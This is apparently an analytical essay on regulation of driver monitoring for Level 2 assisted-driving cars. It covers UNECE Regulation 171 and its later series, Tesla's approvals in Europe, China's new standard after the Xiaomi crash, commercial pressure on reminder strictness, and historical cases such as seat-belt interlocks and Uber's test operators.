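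NHTSA still addresses Level 2 systems through defect investigations. Claims Journal reports that in October 2025 the agency opened one into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. That investigation concerns how the car drives. An investigation into crashes like Ford's was also still pending in mid-2026. Either could lead to a recall, but a recall would bind only the maker involved.

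NHTSA could encourage better monitoring without a binding rule by adding it to its own car ratings. In 2022, it listed driver monitoring among the emerging technologies in a long-term plan for those ratings. The NTSB replied that such technologies were "far from novel" and that many cars already had them. In May 2026, NHTSA proposed its next addition to the ratings, automatic braking for reversing cars.

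## How did Europe and China change their rules on supervised driving?

Europe and China have each written a standard for monitoring the drivers of Level 2 cars, while the United States has none. European rules first required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and later added monitoring of their eyes. The rules now let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads while a camera watches them. In China, carmakers put driver assistance into cheap cars before any binding standard existed, and the government has tightened its rules since early 2025.

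Most of the European rules come from UNECE. A task force drafts them, a working party of government experts reviews the drafts, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations votes. According to the European Commission (2025), adoption requires a qualified majority of the countries present and voting, and the EU settles its common position before each meeting. A change then takes effect six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless enough of them object. A single government can record its doubts but usually can't stop a proposal.

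### From hands alone to hands and eyes

Until 2024, the main European rule for lane centring was UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. It required cars to check only that the driver was holding the wheel. If the driver let go, the car had to show a warning within 15 seconds and add a sound within 30. If the driver still did not respond, it had to switch the steering assistance off within another 30 seconds.

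Regulation 171 has been in force since 22 September 2024. Its first version shortened the time drivers could take their hands off the wheel and added a separate timer for how long they could look away from the road, though the regulation is often described as the rule that allowed hands-off driving.

| Latest time for each step | Regulation 79, hands off | Regulation 171 (2024), hands off | Regulation 171 (2024), eyes off the road |
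|---|---|---|---|
| First reminder | 15 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching | 5 seconds |
| Stronger reminder | 30 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take over | None | None specified | 13 seconds |
| Final response | Steering assistance off by 60 seconds | Car begins a safe stop by 25 or 30 seconds | Car begins a safe stop by 18 seconds |

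The last row may matter most for an unconscious driver. The old rule allowed the car to sound an alarm and stop steering, but the new one requires it to bring itself to a halt.

The eye check has a weakness, though. UNECE lets a carmaker treat the driver as attentive again after a look at the road of "sufficient duration", which can be as short as 0.2 seconds, the same glance that normally reset Ford's timer in the 2022 Mach-E. The regulation requires makers to have some strategy for repeated short glances away, such as demanding a longer look back, but it doesn't set a number. An approval authority that took this requirement seriously would probably have rejected Ford's rule, but a lenient one could accept a fairly weak countermeasure.

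The 2024 version also requires the car to lower its current maximum speed when the posted limit falls below it, and bars makers from offering a standing margin above the limit. Drivers can still choose to go faster, but the car must show them a signal when they do. Makers may not mislead customers about the system's limits or its level of automation.

The original text let the car change lanes only when the driver commanded it or confirmed a lane change that the car had proposed. But the drafters left numbered blanks that they evidently expected to fill. Some were marked "Reserved for hands-off requirements", and another was under the heading for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself.

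### What each later version allows

The first set of changes to the regulation, known as the 01 series, allows what UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) summarizes as system-initiated manoeuvres and "skipping 'hands-on' requests". In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car might start to overtake without the driver choosing it at that moment. The World Forum adopted the series in March 2025. No country objected in the next six months, and according to the United Nations (2025), the series became binding on 26 September 2025, a year and four days after the original regulation.

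Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that by November 2025 BMW had become the first carmaker in Germany, and possibly anywhere, to win approval for a hands-off system under Regulation 171. The system, in the iX3, uses eye tracking to verify lane changes.

The 02 series goes further by allowing the two permissions together and extending one of them to ordinary roads. The World Forum adopted it at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Because of the six-month wait, it can't take effect before late December 2026. If the UN takes as long over the notification as it did for the 01 series, the 02 series will take effect in mid-January 2027.

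| Version | In force | Hands | What the car may start by itself | Monitoring and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 | Before 2024 | On the wheel | Nothing; the driver triggers lane changes | Hands only |
| Regulation 171, original | September 2024 | On the wheel | Nothing; it may propose a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm | Hands and eyes; safe stop if the driver doesn't respond |
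| 01 series | September 2025 | May come off on highways | Manoeuvres on highways, with hands on | Eye check carries the load when hands are off |
| 02 series | Expected around January 2027 | May come off on highways and similar roads | Manoeuvres with hands off on those roads, and with hands on in towns and on rural roads | Stronger monitoring and warnings; reports of serious incidents to approval authorities |

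UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) lists what makers must provide in return for the new permissions, including better detection of disengaged drivers, tests of whether drivers can control the car in complex situations, a safety management system at the company, and regular reports on how the cars perform in use. In December 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposed that makers report cases in which the car starts a manoeuvre while the driver is disengaged. A late amendment to the reporting section added the words "while the driver is detected to be disengaged", so the final text seems to cover something close to that. These figures could be especially useful because they would show how often the scheme's central assumption, that the driver is supervising the car, fails.

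The late amendments also let countries refuse certain type approvals, presumably those issued under earlier versions, after 1 September 2029. Until then, cars built to quite different rules will be on sale at the same time.

The rules on which roads count as highways have been changing too. The original definition requires a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and a ban on pedestrians and cyclists. In 2026 the task force proposed a second category, the "highway-like road". UNECE describes it as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between directions, and no level crossings, junctions or pedestrian crossings on the same level. This definition seems to depend on the road's layout rather than on who may use it. A separate proposal would let cars approved under the 01 series omit hands-on requests on such roads at up to 130 km/h. The working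 party endorsed it in May 2026 and sent it on for a vote scheduled for November.

### Who asked for the changes

The clearest early evidence is a set of slides in which Bocharov (2021) listed the "main requests by the industry" for new assistance rules: a wider range of roads and conditions, more dynamic control, manoeuvres that the system starts, and hands-off systems. By June 2026, the World Forum had granted at least three of the four in some form. The same slide lists causes of crashes, including speeding, following too closely, disengaged drivers and poor judgement. The safety case for the requests was that a car that helps all the time can hold its speed and distance when the driver would not.

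Industry asked first, but governments did much of the work. Sweden submitted a proposal in September 2024 on suppressing hands-on requests. UNECE's list of documents for 2025 shows that the trade associations of the world's carmakers and Europe's suppliers jointly wrote four task force papers, but the European Commission appears more often. The Commission proposed how to proceed with the phase of work that produced the 02 series, surveyed participants' views and presented the drafting group's results. The EU had already decided to vote for the March 2025 changes, and the decision on EUR-Lex, its legal database, describes them as consistent with its policy for the car industry. The record is therefore consistent with commercial pressure, but that pressure influenced the rules through officials who considered a competitive car industry a legitimate public aim.

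In January 2025, two months before the World Forum adopted the 01 series, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom were still asking for evidence from systems already in use. The Joint Research Centre presented tests of Level 2 cars that spring, followed by studies of driver monitoring and driver reactions.

The question came up again a year later, at the working party's meeting in January 2026. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked about the frequent amendments, whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated safety before adopting new ones. Norway's representative asked something similar. The chair of the task force, a Russian official, answered that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the last. This did not address the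 delegates' question, which was whether the last step had worked before the next one was taken. At the time, the 01 series had been binding for less than four months.

Norway's representative then welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but put on record a concern that the new permissions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The concern is partly legal, because a Level 2 driver remains responsible even when the car starts an overtaking manoeuvre by itself. The working party adopted the draft at the same meeting. In May, Norway asked what safety benefit the "highway-like road" concept would bring, and China said the concept was incompatible with its own road classification.

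The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, made the fullest case against the 02 series. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) argues that in roundabouts, at junctions and near pedestrian crossings, a driver has almost no chance to override a bad decision by the system unless their foot is already over the brake. It also argues that drivers can look ahead without being mentally ready, and says ETSC knew of no data showing that the existing safeguards were sufficient on real roads. After the vote, ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) said the rules "prioritise marketing of new vehicle features over human-centric safety". Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds who works with the group, had already warned in ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe* that such systems can easily mislead drivers into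 believing the car drives itself.

A rule that adds a camera to watch the driver's eyes and keeps the hands-on requirement is clearly stricter than Regulation 79. Removing the hands-on request afterwards is harder to defend. It takes away one of two signals, though the NTSB wants monitoring to use more than one, and it removes the small physical involvement that keeps a driver's hands where an emergency would need them. But a driver who gets fewer pointless reminders may take the remaining ones more seriously. Nobody has yet published road data from Europe that would settle whether removing the request was a good change.

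### Warnings in every new car

Rules for cars in general became stricter while those for Level 2 systems loosened. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has had to warn a distracted driver, whether or not the car can steer itself. Newly approved models have had to do so since July 2024. The car must give a warning when the driver has looked down, towards a lap or a low screen, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. An older requirement to warn of drowsiness has covered all new cars since July 2024.

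As a result, the general rule is, oddly, stricter about looking down at motorway speed than Regulation 171, which allows five seconds when the car is steering itself. That driver's attention is more likely to wander, and the driver has to recognize the car's mistakes as well as other people's, although one can argue that a car that holds its lane gives the driver more time.

The UN has since adopted regulations covering both European warnings. UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) and UNECE's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) record that 35 countries voted for each regulation, with none against and no abstentions. Countries outside the EU can now adopt a ready-made test, although the regulations don't oblige them to require the equipment.

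A mandatory warning costs carmakers money but guarantees a market for the suppliers of cameras and software, so commercial interests were divided. Once a carmaker has to fit a camera to a small hatchback, using that camera for hands-free driving adds much less cost. The stricter rule for every car therefore made the looser rule for Level 2 cars easier to use.

Euro NCAP adds an incentive through ratings that carmakers can advertise. When it first graded assisted-driving systems, in 2020, it scored how much the car helped and how well it kept the driver engaged, then capped the assistance score at the engagement score. Tesla's Model 3 earned 87 points out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for engagement, so it received a "moderate" grade, behind cars that steered less capably. Under that formula, a maker with a lower engagement score gains nothing from better assistance until it improves how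 the car monitors the driver. Euro NCAP has since added camera monitoring to its main star ratings, with tighter time limits than the law sets. Its standards have to exceed the law's, because a rating that only repeated legal minimums would give makers nothing to compete for.

### The Netherlands approves Tesla's system

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) its first approval in Europe. The approval went beyond what even the 02 series permits. Drivers do not have to hold the wheel, inside or outside cities, as long as their hands are free to take over at once. The 02 series would require hands on the wheel in a city whenever the car starts manoeuvres by itself.

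Tesla could do this because of Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which lets one country provisionally approve a new technology that existing rules don't allow. The maker must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Ford had used the same article to bring hands-free BlueCruise to European motorways.

RDW examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. Popa reports 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and more than 400 requirements. That much testing should have revealed common faults, but it can't reveal much about deaths. Western Europe has very roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so we would expect fewer than 0.01 deaths in 1.6 million kilometres of ordinary driving.

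Tesla relied on fleet statistics for the rest. *Article 39*, a page of evidence for the application, reports that the system performed at least as well as manual driving. The studies separate highways from city streets and compare drivers with and without active safety features, which removes one of the main faults in the company's American crash figures. Tesla acknowledges limits to how finely it can break the data down. Like the American figures, the results reflect the work of human supervisors as well as the system.

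The monitoring in the Dutch version seems fairly demanding. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are available. If the driver is inattentive, the car gives a series of signals and eventually locks the system for a time. Drivers must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. A quiz can correct a buyer who thinks the car is autonomous, but it probably does little about complacency, which also affects drivers who know what their systems can do.

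RDW said that strict, continuous monitoring makes Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems". Outsiders cannot check this because the assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* reports that ETSC sent RDW detailed questions about its evidence, how the monitoring works, and how far it had considered the American investigations. RDW has said publicly that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, both crashes in the United States and favourable American statistics are weaker evidence about the safety of the European version.

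Before the approval, Tesla openly put commercial pressure on the regulator, RDW. It told its followers on X that a decision was due in February 2026, and urged owners to contact RDW to thank it and show their enthusiasm. RDW asked people to stop, saying the messages took up its customer service's time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule. The approval came about two months after Tesla's date. If Tesla hoped to hurry the regulator, it visibly failed, though the delay doesn't prove that the campaign had no influence.

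### Other countries follow, and Brussels waits

Under Article 39, other EU countries may accept a provisional approval without testing the car themselves. Lithuania did so first and Estonia followed, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark joined on 10 June. The Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour (ETSC, 2026). Two days later, ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of all the countries that had not yet decided. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had accepted the Dutch approval, the largest being Italy.

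Approval for the whole EU is harder to get. It requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). A dozen mostly small countries fall well short of that. The committee of national experts that decides held two meetings without a vote. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the agenda for the 6 October meeting set aside 25 minutes for further discussion, and that speeding was among governments' concerns. The next meeting was postponed from 1 to 15 December.

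By then Tesla was calling the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, a name that fits Regulation 171's ban on misleading descriptions much better than the old one. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says a vote is possible on the 15th. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make safety-related changes before it can get EU-wide approval. At the start of December 2026, the system was legal in some EU countries but not in others, and the EU as a whole had not decided whether to approve it.

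ETSC also objected to how the decision is made. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) complains of "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors", and its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), from the same day, asks the Commission for an open process. The complaint has some force. Dozens of governments publicly negotiated the rule that hands must stay on the wheel in towns, but one authority approved an exception to it using a confidential file, and other countries then relied on that authority's judgement.

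### China's race and the Xiaomi crash

In China, the pressure came first from competition between carmakers. On 10 February 2025, BYD, the country's largest, announced that it would put its "God's Eye" driver assistance into almost all its models at no extra charge, including a small car that sold for 69,800 yuan (less than $10,000). Rivals such as Geely and Chery soon made similar announcements. Driver assistance had been a reason to buy an expensive car, but buyers came to expect it in any car, and companies advertised it as "intelligent driving".

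China's government began to react before the fatal crash that later came to symbolize the problem. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology started work on a mandatory standard in 2024. At the end of February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator issued a notice tightening their control over approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected cars.

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three young women died. According to a timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigation-assisted driving on, towards a stretch where roadworks had closed its lane. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, steered and braked, but the car struck the barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds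 after the warning.

Xiaomi said the monitoring had worked earlier in the trip, giving a mild distraction warning about 16 minutes before the crash and a reminder to hold the wheel about eight minutes before. The timeline doesn't show where the driver was looking in the final seconds. A stricter monitor might have ensured that the driver was watching the road when the roadworks came into view. But the more obvious failure was that the car recognized the barrier very late, leaving the driver a couple of seconds to respond at motorway speed.

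The crash dominated Chinese news, and 18 days later, on 16 April, the ministry called in about 60 industry representatives. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "intelligent driving" in advertisements for Level 2 systems, and to use the official term, "combined driver assistance". It also told them not to test unfinished features on customers through over-the-air updates, and to get approval before releasing significant changes.

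The limit on updates is the more unusual measure. Tesla could change its monitoring after the American recall without asking NHTSA first, but a Chinese maker now risks trouble for releasing such a change without approval. The approval requirement may delay good fixes, including improvements to driver monitoring. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s because their highway assistance might not recognize or respond adequately to some unusual situations. The remedy was a software update, released under the market regulator's supervision.

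### The Chinese standard

The ministry published a draft of the mandatory standard for comment that same month. The final version, GB 47955—2026, was approved on 27 June 2026 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that it sets requirements for single-lane systems, systems that can change lanes, and navigation-assisted systems that follow a route. By the time it was approved, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China already had combined driver assistance, and more than 30 percent had the navigation-assisted kind.

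Chinese officials started from UN Regulation 171. In 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's report of the ministry's announcement, the ministry says its standard agrees with the regulation on the core technical content but sets more detailed requirements for where a system may operate, how it detects the driver's state and what makers tell users. The standard also adds track tests with defined pass conditions. The announcement gives no limits on how long drivers may take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, so it doesn't show whether China's monitoring is stricter than Europe's or only more precisely specified.

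Regulation 171 leaves much to be agreed between the carmaker and the approval authority, including how to handle repeated short glances. A fixed test with a pass mark gives a lenient authority less discretion, but it also makes it easier for engineers to design for the test. China tries to limit that by combining track tests with road trials and a review of documents, as Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) explains. The Chinese standard also covers data recording and requires carmakers to provide user training.

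### Negotiation in Europe, a crash in China

Broadly, Europe loosened its hands-on duty through negotiation, but it added the eye check before it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and it also required distraction warnings in every new car. The Xiaomi crash explains some of China's tighter measures better than others. The timing makes it very likely that the crash prompted the April 2025 meeting, or at least its severity. Work on the mandatory standard was already under way before the crash, but the crash may have made the final text stricter or harder for carmakers to resist.

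The two governments also faced different markets. European drivers could not legally buy the more capable systems until regulators wrote a rule or granted an exemption, so every rule change looked like a new permission. Chinese drivers already had these systems, so any binding rule would look like a restriction. China's ministry still presents its standard as support for the industry's healthy development, and the European Commission gave much the same reason for relaxing its rules.

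ETSC argues that Europe is "driving blind" compared with the United States, because no EU agency collects reports of assisted-driving crashes and investigates them independently. Under the 02 series, carmakers will report serious incidents to the authorities that approved their cars. For Tesla's system, that authority would be RDW, which would be judging the results of its own decision to approve the system.

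## How much of the loosening did commercial pressure cause?

Carmakers asked European regulators for hands-off driving and got it, and Musk has repeatedly promised Tesla owners fewer reminders. Both facts are consistent with commercial pressure loosening the checks on drivers. But companies also profit from changes they make for other reasons, so a carmaker's gain from a looser check doesn't show why it loosened the check.

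### How competition could weaken a check

The argument is that reminders annoy drivers, and some respond by using the system less, cancelling a subscription or buying a different car. A rival attracts those drivers by reminding them less often, and the first maker relaxes its own check to keep up. Both makers can do this because part of the harm from inattention falls on other people.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What is public |
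|---|---|---|
| Reminders annoy drivers | Surveys and complaints | Surveyed owners found ordinary reminders mildly annoying and lockouts much worse; many Tesla owners complained about the more frequent reminders of 2018 |
| Annoyance costs the maker money | Sales, usage or cancellations before and after a change in strictness | Ford reports that its updates increased usage, but not that laxer monitoring was the reason |
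| A rival gains by reminding drivers less | Buyers who change brands because of the check | Nothing direct |
| The first maker follows | Internal documents, or time limits that move together across brands | Nothing on time limits, though Geely and Chery quickly followed BYD in offering driver assistance widely |
| Other people bear part of the cost | Records of who gets hurt and who pays | People outside the automated car died in San Antonio, Philadelphia and Key Largo |

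The evidence that commercial pressure caused the loosening is fairly good for the first and last steps of the argument but thin for the steps between. Some owners certainly want less supervision. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes people who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives. But these people bought a car that monitors them and then defeated the monitoring, so their videos don't show how many buyers would choose a different brand to avoid it.

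Owners also bear some of the risk. Joshua Brown and the driver in the Mountain View crash both died in their own Teslas, so buyers have a selfish reason to want effective driver monitoring. That reason may feel weak, because nearly every drive ends safely whether or not the driver watches the road.

Even a carmaker with no rivals would have a commercial motive to reduce reminders if they discouraged customers from using a feature they pay for. Evidence that a company relaxed a check to please customers is therefore not enough to show a race between companies.

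### What companies have said about their motives

Musk gave the plainest statement of a commercial motive at Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him describing texting at the wheel as "kind of the killer" application because "that's really what people want to do". He called the car "a little strict" about where drivers look, and said Tesla would look closely at safety statistics before relaxing the monitoring.

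Musk also made a safety argument. According to Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14* (2025), a fan site's account of the meeting, he said that people were switching Full Self-Driving off, texting, and switching it back on, which he called "less safe". He may be right, since a strict check does harm if it pushes people into texting while they steer by hand.

Whether a looser check would help depends on how much more people would text. Suppose texting for a minute is three times as dangerous in manual driving as with the system on, and that everyone who texts now switches the system off first. Allowing drivers to text with the system on would then reduce the total danger only if texting time less than tripled. Tesla's cars can record when drivers switch the system off and on, so the company could publish how often drivers do what Musk described.

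Tesla's reported rejection of eye tracking before 2018 is harder to classify. Ubergizmo (2018) quotes the Wall Street Journal's anonymous source as saying, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." Cost is a commercial reason, but Musk's confidence is a belief about engineering, since money spent on watching the driver is wasted if the car will soon drive itself. Thubron's *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs* also reports a fear that eye tracking might not work for all drivers, which is close to Musk's own explanation. All three reasons may have contributed. The decision also left a weak check in place rather than loosening one.

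For most other changes, including Tesla's hidden setting, outsiders have to infer the motive. The NTSB describes carmakers in general as "balancing convenience, functionality, and safety considerations" without federal guidelines. That description is probably accurate, but it doesn't identify a time limit that any carmaker relaxed for convenience.

### Better sensors, false alarms and weak regulators

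Checking which drivers get fewer warnings helps to separate commercial pressure from more innocent explanations. A better sensor or a fix for false alarms should mostly reduce warnings to drivers who were paying attention. If inattentive drivers also get fewer warnings, the maker needs some other justification.

Better sensors explain much of the move from monitoring drivers through the steering wheel to monitoring them with a camera, but they don't explain permission to text. When a camera correctly detects that a driver is looking at a phone, that is a reason to warn the driver, yet Musk announced that in some traffic the car wouldn't.

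False alarms are a serious explanation for the loosening because they can themselves reduce safety. Drivers who get warnings while watching the road learn that the warnings mean little, and may respond more slowly to a real one or cover the camera. General Motors' release notes for a 2026 Cadillac Vistiq update fit this explanation. They list changes to attention monitoring that "help reduce unnecessary OnStar escalation calls" (OnStar is GM's connected-services business). Fewer needless calls would spare attentive drivers and save GM staff time. The notes omit the number of calls and whether the change also delayed any necessary ones, so an outsider can't apply the test.

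Political deregulation explains much less about the checks inside American cars, because no federal rule set their time limits. It does help explain the slower crash reporting that NHTSA allowed in 2025, but its effect there is hard to separate from that of commercial pressure. Tesla had opposed the reporting requirement, and a government can deregulate because companies ask it to.

A regulator with too few staff, or too little success in writing rules, can let a carmaker relax a reminder without consequences, but it can't give the carmaker a motive to do so. NHTSA's limited capacity therefore explains well why the United States has no standard and why weak checks lasted so long, but it does little to explain why a carmaker made any particular change to its software. Limited regulatory capacity and commercial pressure can also act together, and in Tesla's case they probably did.

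### Are the cars safe enough to need less watching?

Makers may also relax a check because they believe the car needs less supervision. Musk was already using a version of this argument in May 2018. In the post that SlashGear reproduces, he wrote that the eye-tracking story ignored Tesla's record as the safest car on the road, about four times better than average. After the NTSB investigated a crash in Culver City, California, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance".

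Comparing a Tesla with the average American car mostly compares a new, expensive car with a much older one. Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids that mistake, but the roads still differ, which can make a system with no effect on safety look safer than manual driving. In a hypothetical example, cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not the system is on. Owners do 90 percent of their automated miles on highways, but only 30 percent of their manual miles. The maker would record one crash every 3.6 million miles with the system on and one every 1.3 million with it off, making the system look 2.7 times as safe as manual driving.

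Tesla's figures for late 2022 differed by a factor of about 3.5. Differences in roads alone could plausibly produce most of a gap that size, but the example uses invented percentages, so it can't show that Autopilot had no benefit.

Driver age distorts the figures in a similar way. Teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged people, and few teenagers own a new car with driver assistance. A comparison with the national average therefore attributes to the system some of the safety that comes from its owners' age. That age advantage could shrink if Tesla attracts more very old drivers, whom it has been featuring in its videos, because crash rates rise again late in life.

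Comparing the same owners with the system on and off would remove the age problem, but it works badly for the people who use the system most. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who do almost no manual driving. The little they do is probably unusual, such as short trips, or driving in bad weather or in places where the system performs poorly.

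Tesla's critics sometimes use figures that are no better. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Tesla's reports to NHTSA had averaged about 45 a month from July 2021 to December 2025, but without mileage figures, the increase doesn't show whether crashes per mile rose.

General Motors does publish miles, and GM (2026) announced in April that its customers had driven a billion miles hands-free with Super Cruise, in nearly 750,000 vehicles. Even that is too few to settle the matter by counting deaths, because deaths are rare. A billion miles of ordinary American driving involves very roughly a dozen deaths, and fewer on highways. If we expected five deaths and observed two, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight. Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clearer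 answer, provided the maker learns about them.

NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes, by contrast, can't give a crash rate, but it found many crashes with a hazard in plain view, which shows that those cars still needed a supervisor, whatever their average record. The NTSB's report on a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it seldom fails.

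A carmaker could test whether relaxing a check is safe by sending the looser version to a randomly chosen half of its cars, then comparing crashes, hard braking and late takeovers. Software updates make such an experiment cheap, but it would expose other road users to a risk they hadn't agreed to, which is a good reason to involve a regulator.

### When watching the driver helps to sell the car

General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera facing the driver, when Tesla still monitored drivers through steering-wheel torque. Jalopnik noted in 2018 that GM already had the kind of eye tracking Tesla had reportedly turned down. The camera allowed GM to sell hands-free highway driving, which a torque check would have ruled out.

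The rival that bothered drivers least about keeping their hands on the wheel also had the better check on their eyes, which complicates the simple argument that competition loosened oversight. When Tesla later replaced most of its wheel reminders with gaze monitoring, it may have been both matching a competitor's convenience and adopting a better sensor.

Super Cruise has also become a good business, so drivers evidently will pay for a system that watches their faces. InsideEVs (2026) reports that GM ended 2025 with more than 620,000 subscribers, up 80 percent in a year. Subscription Insider's *GM and Tesla Report Growing Demand for Connected-Car Subscription* (2026) reports that GM added about 70,000 more in the second quarter of 2026 and expected to pass 850,000 by the end of the year. It also reports that second-quarter revenue from the service was about 70 percent higher than a year earlier.

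Ford sells something similar. According to the NTSB, an owner whose BlueCruise subscription lapses can still use lane centring and adaptive cruise control, but only with hands on the wheel. Subscribers pay to take their hands off the wheel, which Ford can allow because the car monitors their gaze instead of checking their hands.

Buyers value free hands, however, and probably not a strict camera. The Ford that crashed in San Antonio had a camera, but a 0.2-second glance could reset its timer. A three-second limit would have cost Ford little in hardware, but it might have annoyed some subscribers, and few buyers would have known to ask for it. Carmakers therefore have a commercial incentive to install gaze monitoring and set it leniently. Euro NCAP's ratings counter the incentive to be lenient.

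Subscriptions probably strengthen both the incentive to loosen monitoring and the incentive to keep it strict. A subscriber annoyed by the reminders can stop paying the next month, while someone who bought the feature outright can only complain. Subscribers can also cancel after a well-publicized death. Figures on why people cancel would show which matters more, and GM and Ford presumably have them.

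The sales figures don't show that Super Cruise keeps drivers attentive. In the owner survey, its users were the most comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

### The car that would not start without a seat belt

In the 1970s, American drivers got rid of a safety check, and competition between carmakers played no part. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report from the US National Academies, describes how NHTSA let carmakers choose, from January 1972, between automatic restraints, such as air bags, and a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if a front-seat occupant was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, which drivers could silence by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

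NHTSA then required an interlock in every 1974-model car, from 15 August 1973. The engine would not start until the people in front had sat down and pulled out or fastened their belts. In a study of 19 cities, about 67 percent of drivers in cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with about 28 percent in 1973 models with only the buzzer and light. The effect faded as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it.

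Drivers hated the interlock, and Congress received a huge number of angry letters. The U.S. Congress's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* became law on 27 October that year. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), a memo written two days earlier, summarizes the bill as prohibiting both the interlock and continuous buzzers. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), President Gerald Ford still gave his "strongest recommendation" that all Americans buckle up.

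NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a 1976 test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the eight-second version wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder. Drivers tolerated the reminder, but it had no measurable effect on belt use. The reminder was still the federal requirement in 2004.

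Because the interlock was compulsory for every maker, no company could win customers by leaving it out. It was removed because annoyed voters put pressure on Congress. Pressure to match competitors therefore seems less essential to the loosening of a check than the usual argument suggests, since an unpopular check can disappear even when a regulator has stopped companies from competing over it.

Carmakers' efforts to avoid a requirement on their cars then led, unexpectedly, to stricter rules for drivers. In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered automatic restraints for new cars, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. The industry campaigned heavily for such laws. The states missed the target, but by 1992 their laws covered 93 percent of the population, and belt use had risen considerably.

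### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving division originally put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simpler, and that having one operator per car let it run more test cars.

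Uber's own explanation thus includes a commercial motive, though not one that came from customers. The company wanted to develop its system faster. Other companies made a different choice under similar pressure. Cruise, GM's self-driving affiliate, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

On 18 March 2018, less than five months after the change, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. The operator had looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

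The NTSB said a second person in the car might have seen Herzberg and would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television. It concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection. Uber also had some warning of the danger. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos.

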